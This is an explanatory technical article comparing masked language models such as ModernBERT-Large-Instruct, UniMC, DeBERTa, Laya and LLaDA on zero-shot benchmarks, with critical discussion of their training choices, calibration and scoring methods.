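UniMC, an earlier masked model for zero-shot tasks, also turns every task into a multiple-choice question with neutral symbols such as "A" and "B". Normally every position in a masked model can draw on every other, so the vector for "A" may pick up information about option B. UniMC changes the network to block these connections, so each letter can draw only on the description of its own option. Clavié and colleagues wanted to find out how well a model could perform without this change.

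### A mistake that raised the score

Training a model only on letters and other short answers might make it forget what it learned in pretraining. As a precaution, Clavié and colleagues replaced the answer task with ordinary masked-word prediction in a fifth of the examples, hiding 30 percent of the tokens. PET includes some masked-word prediction for the same reason.

In their first version of this, a bug made the program give the mask symbol, instead of the original word, as the correct answer for every hidden token. The model quickly learned to predict "mask" whenever a text had several blanks, and after that it learned almost nothing more from these examples. Clavié and colleagues fixed the bug, trained again and compared three versions on MMLU, which has four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. The figures are percentages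 of correct answers.

| Training examples | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 37.07 | 13.15 |
| 80% answers, 20% ordinary masked words | 41.83 | 14.74 |
| 80% answers, 20% with the bug | 43.06 | 17.16 |
| Guessing | 25 | 10 |

The faulty version did best, and did so again when they repeated the training with other random starting points. They suggest that the useless examples act as regularization, keeping the model from fitting the training data too closely, but this is still a guess. Most of the gain on MMLU, 4.8 of the 6.0 points, also appeared with the correct version. In none of the three runs did they try simply leaving out a fifth of the answer examples.

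Clavié and colleagues kept the bug in their final model because of these results, so they chose the training method using the same two tests they reported. Perez and colleagues objected to this kind of selection in few-shot learning. Clavié and colleagues had also tried several shares of masked-word examples before settling on a fifth. The selection probably raises the score only slightly, because MMLU has thousands of questions, but 43.06 is the best of several scores.

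### Scores on knowledge questions

The next table compares ModernBERT-Large-Instruct with other models, including two masked models that don't predict words. One is a ModernBERT-Large trained on many tasks rewritten as entailment, which decides whether the text implies each label. The other is a RoBERTa-large trained on a form of next-sentence prediction.

| Model | Type | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
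| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct | masked, fills the blank | 43.1 | 17.2 |
| UniMC | masked, fills the blank | 38.5 | 18.8 |
| ModernBERT-Large, entailment | masked, classification head | 36.1 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-large, next sentence | masked, next-sentence method | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| SmolLM2-360M | generative | 35.8 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | generative | 33.7 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | generative | 45.8 | 22.6 |
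| SmolLM2-1.7B | generative | 48.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | generative | 59.7 | 32.1 |

On MMLU, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct beats every model of about its size, including the two small generative ones. Clavié and colleagues note that it reaches 93 percent of Llama 3.2-1B's score with 60 percent fewer parameters. That ratio slightly overstates ModernBERT's relative performance, because any model can get 25 percent by guessing. Above that baseline, ModernBERT scores 18.1 points to Llama's 20.8, or 87 percent as much. Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about four times as many parameters as ModernBERT, scores far higher than both.

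The lead over small generative models is less certain than it appears, because Clavié and colleagues took those models' scores from other publications, which may have used different prompts. They also didn't train a small generative model on the same 20 million examples, so it is hard to know how much of the seven-point lead over SmolLM2-360M comes from masked pretraining and how much from practice in answering questions.

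UniMC leads on MMLU-Pro by only 1.7 points. Clavié and colleagues think its blocked connections help it tell ten options apart. This is plausible, because similar options can become hard to distinguish when every position uses information from all the others.

### Scores on classification

Zero-shot classification is hard to test fairly because most well-known datasets are in FLAN or in the training data of the rival models. Clavié and colleagues used three tasks from RAFT, the collection Schick and Schütze had used to test PET. The model must decide whether a sentence describes a bad reaction to a drug, whether a research paper's impact statement involves AI safety risks, and, in One Stop English, which of three reading levels a text was written for.

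| Model | Drug reactions | Impact statements | One Stop English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large-Instruct | 53.3 | 85.5 | 20.6 |
| UniMC | 23.3 | 74.0 | 36.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, next sentence | 43.6 | 75.0 | 40.7 |
| ModernBERT-Large, entailment | 65.2 | 58.7 | 21.1 |

The entailment model's 65.2 is not a zero-shot score, because its training data included the drug sentences. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct is the best of the other models on two of the three tasks. Clavié and colleagues describe this as strong performance across domains, but the evidence for that is weak.

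RAFT's online evaluation was no longer running, so for the impact statements they used the 50 labelled examples that RAFT provides for training. One more correct answer out of 50 raises accuracy by two points, so the lead of 10.5 points over the RoBERTa model amounts to roughly five texts. The paper doesn't name the measure, but it is probably F1. It can't be plain accuracy, because 85.53 percent of 50 is not a whole number. On the drug sentences, the model's score of 53.3 is barely better than random guessing between the two possible answers, which would score about 50.

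ModernBERT-Large-Instruct scored 20.6 on One Stop English, where guessing would get about 33 because each text exists in all three levels. The low score suggests that it gave most texts nearly the same level, since always choosing one of three equally common labels yields an average F1 of 17. The two models that scored higher did little better than guessing.

### The same training on older models

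Clavié and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure with two other masked models. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, has about as many parameters as ModernBERT-Large. Like ModernBERT, GTE-en-MLM-Large has a modern architecture and can process long texts, but its pretraining data were less varied.

| Model before instruction training | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Drug reactions | Impact statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
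| ModernBERT-Large | 43.06 | 17.16 | 53.31 | 85.53 |
| GTE-en-MLM-Large | 36.69 | 14.47 | 20.26 | 79.48 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 33.11 | 14.47 | 16.24 | 44.0 |

RoBERTa scores 8 points above guessing on MMLU, and ModernBERT scores 18 points above. Both were trained on the same 20 million examples, so the examples alone can't explain the ten-point gap. This makes the comparison useful for the old question of whether training reveals what a model has stored or teaches it something new. ModernBERT must have had some advantage before the training, either more knowledge of the exam subjects or a greater readiness to learn the format. The scores don't show which it was, and Clavié and colleagues don't report an MMLU score for ModernBERT-Large before the training, which would have helped.

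Clavié and colleagues attribute most of the difference to ModernBERT's large and varied pretraining data and a smaller part to its architecture. GTE partly supports this, since it shares the modern architecture yet is closer to RoBERTa than to ModernBERT on MMLU. But the three models differ in too many ways to separate the causes cleanly. The comparison may also favor ModernBERT for reasons unrelated to its quality, because they developed the recipe on that model. RoBERTa can process only 512 tokens, which is a handicap when a question and its options are long.

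Even so, the result should change how one interprets earlier failures. If somebody had tried this training on RoBERTa alone, the score of 33 percent would have looked like proof that a masked model can't learn to follow instructions through its word-prediction head. Much of the evidence against cloze prompting comes from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. For example, ALBERT learned as well from a remark about bonito flakes as from a proper instruction, but this may have been because of ALBERT itself rather than masked training in general. Nobody has shown that ModernBERT would do better on that test, though.

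The result gives less reason to revise the conclusions about fact recall. ModernBERT-large was hardly better than RoBERTa-large on the BEAR questions until it was trained on instructions, after which its advantage was large. An unmodified ModernBERT may therefore be no better than RoBERTa at ordinary cloze prompts.

Clavié and colleagues also compared the blank with a classification head when labelled data is plentiful. They trained ModernBERT-Large-Instruct further on each of seven tests, still using the blank, and trained ordinary ModernBERT-Large with a new head on the same data. The blank averaged 84.7 percent and the new head 84.4 percent. The blank was ahead by almost two points on five-grade film reviews and behind by about one on the two-grade version. As with PET, the advantage of reusing the word-prediction head more or less disappears once there are enough examples. The small remaining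 difference doesn't isolate the effect of the head, because only ModernBERT-Large-Instruct had also been through instruction training.

### More masks and examples, with no training

A masked model can be made to follow instructions without changing its weights. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, did this with DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The largest DeBERTa has 1.5 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as ModernBERT-Large. Samuel compared it with GPT-3, which came out around the same time in 2020, using the same tasks and nearly all of the same prompts.

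To make DeBERTa write text, a program adds a mask at the end of the prompt, has the model fill it, and repeats with another mask after the new word. A single mask doesn't work well because DeBERTa's training texts always finish with an end marker, and the model tends to predict a full stop when the mask comes directly before that marker. The program therefore puts two more masks before the end marker and fills only the first of the three. Samuel chose two because DeBERTa's pretraining had hidden up to three tokens in a row.

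For multiple-choice questions, the program scores each option by a modified pseudo-log-likelihood. The ordinary version favours long words with DeBERTa too. It gives "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" a score of −2.1 and the far more common "super" a score of −9.6. Samuel corrects this by also masking the two tokens after the one being predicted. Kauf and Ivanova did something similar within words, but Samuel's masking can continue into the next word. When predicting "San" in "San Francisco", it would hide "Francisco" too.

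The table compares DeBERTa with the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3, first with no solved examples in the prompt and then with several. Scores are percentages, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

| Test | DeBERTa, no examples | GPT-3, no examples | DeBERTa, several | GPT-3, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE, average of eight tasks | 65.4 | 55.9 | 69.6 | 60.0 |
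| RTE (entailment, part of SuperGLUE) | 64.3 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 50.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 62.0 | 54.7 | 62.5 | 54.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science, multiple choice) | 55.1 | 53.8 | 57.7 | 59.1 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions, no options) | 6.9 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 32.1 |
| Translation, average of six directions | 1.3 | 3.2 | 15.0 | 24.9 |

DeBERTa is clearly better at language understanding. With one example in the prompt, it averages 68.4 on SuperGLUE, almost matching the 68.9 of the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning DeBERTa on the tasks adds more than 20 points, so prompting leaves much of its ability unused.

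In this comparison, DeBERTa had the advantage of more than three times as much training computation as the GPT-3 model of similar size. But GPT-3 had about nine times as much training text, and the prompts had been developed for it. Samuel changed only the translation prompt, because the original produced no meaningful output.

On RTE, RoBERTa-large did no better than guessing without training when given the prompt of Gao and colleagues, while DeBERTa, also unchanged, scored 64.3 percent. The two tests differ in model size, wording and scoring method, so it isn't clear which of these made the difference. But masked models can evidently do better on entailment without training than RoBERTa did. According to Clavié and colleagues, the method works only for models with at least 900 million parameters, which would explain why nobody saw such results with BERT or RoBERTa.

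On quiz questions, DeBERTa did much worse than GPT-3. Samuel suspects this is a general weakness of masked training. When a model learns by filling blanks, the surrounding text often contains the missing fact, so there is less need to store it in the weights. Clavié and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their MMLU results, in which a masked model outscored generative models of its size.

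The two findings may differ because MMLU lists the possible answers, whereas TriviaQA requires the model to produce the exact words. In Samuel's experiments, DeBERTa and GPT-3 are nearly level on ARC-Easy, which also lists the answers. On BEAR, where the model again chooses from given answers, masked models scored slightly higher than left-to-right models of the same size. So masked models may recognize correct answers about as well as generative ones but be worse at writing them out. DeBERTa was also trained on less text, which could explain part of its deficit.

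Generating text with a masked model is also slow. A left-to-right model can store its intermediate results for the text so far and reuse them for each new word. DeBERTa has to process the whole text again for each new word, because a word added at the end can change the vectors of all the earlier ones. Clavié and colleagues' method avoids this by predicting only one token, in a single pass.

### Laya and a mask for every option

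Masked models unexpectedly attracted wide attention in September 2026. On 18 September, Nandakishor Mukkunnoth of the Indian company ConvAI Innovations released Laya, an open model for sorting texts and answering structured questions about them. Laya was a response to Jev, a closed commercial model released two days earlier. The English version of Laya is built on ModernBERT-large.

A user gives Laya a text, such as an email, and one or more questions with lists of possible answers. As Maier (2026) explains in *Laya, Jev and the Return of the Discriminative Model*, the program inserts a separate mask token for each option. The model computes a score sᵢ at the mask of option i, and a softmax over each question's options turns the scores into probabilities.

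This resembles the restricted softmax over label words, except that Laya gives each option its own blank and the blanks compete with each other. In an ordinary cloze prompt, several words compete for one blank. Laya's options can be new for every request, so the user can add a category without retraining the model.

Laya's scores probably don't come from the word-prediction head. Maier calls the part that produces them a decision head, and Laya has 421 million parameters, 26 million more than ModernBERT-Large, which suggests an additional layer. Its Hugging Face page, ConvAI Innovations' *convaiinnovations/laya*, also lists it under text classification, not mask filling. If so, Laya uses the mask only as a place to read a vector from, and no vocabulary word stands for an answer. That would make it closer to a classification head that can handle new labels than to cloze prompting.

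Laya's training reward is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the model reports the true probabilities. One of the rules Laya uses, the logarithmic rule, gives a reward of log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the first of two options is right in 70 percent of similar cases. A model that always reports 0.7 for that option gets an average reward of 0.7 · log 0.7 + 0.3 · log 0.3 = −0.61. If it always reports 0.95 instead, its average reward falls to 0.7 · log 0.95 + 0.3 · log 0.05 = −0.93.

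Maier reports that the developer measured Laya's accuracy at 95.0 percent on AG News, which has four topics, and 59.5 percent on a test with six emotions. On Banking77, where the model sorts bank customers' questions into 77 categories, its accuracy was only 42.5 percent. The developer attributes this to the fixed number of tokens that all the options of a question share. With 77 options, each gets three or four tokens, and many descriptions become indistinguishable when the program cuts them that short. The input format therefore accounts for part of the drop.

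The AG News figure is almost too good for a zero-shot result. ModernBERT-Large with a classification head reached 95.3 percent after Clavié and colleagues trained it on AG News examples, while the unchanged RoBERTa-large averaged 69.5 percent. Laya's training data may have included AG News or something very similar. Clavié and colleagues looked for less familiar tests because of this problem.

Despite the scoring rule, Laya's probabilities were badly off at first. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 46.6 percentage points. A proper rule encourages honest probabilities only on the kind of data in the training, and doesn't guarantee them elsewhere. The developer reduced the error to 8.1 points by dividing the scores by a number T, called the temperature, before the softmax:

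q(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σ exp(sⱼ / T), with the sum running over the options j of the question

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and T = 3, for example, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer fitted one temperature for each type of question, which requires examples with known answers, so the 8.1 points are not strictly a zero-shot result, even if the accuracy is.

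Adjusting the temperature doesn't help when the model can't process the language. *I Built Non-Autoregressive Decision Models with RL a Year Ago* (Mukkunnoth, 2026) describes a test in 51 languages with 20 options per question. On 100 questions in Khmer, the English version of Laya got none right, with an average confidence of 95.2 percent. In Hebrew, its accuracy was 6 percent and its confidence was 96.4 percent. Its average confidence never fell below 88.5 percent in any language. A higher temperature would lower the confidence in both Khmer and English, so a user still couldn't tell from it which answers to distrust. Mukkunnoth's solution is a separate program that first checks the script of the text and sends anything the English model can't handle to a multilingual model.

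Mukkunnoth advertises that Laya "cannot hallucinate" because it doesn't generate text. Laya can't invent a category that isn't on the list, but the Khmer test shows that it can confidently choose the wrong one.

### Masked models with billions of parameters

Masked diffusion models use the same training task on a much larger scale. LLaDA, from 2025, has eight billion parameters, about 20 times as many as ModernBERT-Large. BERT's training masks a fixed share of the tokens, while LLaDA's masks a random share, from almost none to all of them, so LLaDA also learns to fill in texts that are mostly blank. To write an answer, a program adds a row of masks to the prompt. The model predicts all the masked tokens, and the program keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again, repeating until no masks remain. The multilingual X-FACTR experiments filled in names in a similar order, and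 with LLaDA, too, someone has to choose the number of masks.

Benchmarks score these models in two ways. For a mathematics problem, the evaluator checks the text that the model writes. For a multiple-choice question, a program can estimate how probable each option is. It hides a random number l of the option's L tokens and computes

(L / l) · Σ log p(hidden token | everything still visible), with the sum running over the l hidden tokens

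The program repeats this with different random choices and takes the average, which approximates a lower bound on the option's log probability. A pseudo-log-likelihood hides one token at a time and can be much too high for a long name. This estimate is less prone to that error because it often hides most of the name at once. If the options are single letters, L and l are both 1, the mask can go in only one place, and the method is the same as an ordinary cloze prompt with one blank.
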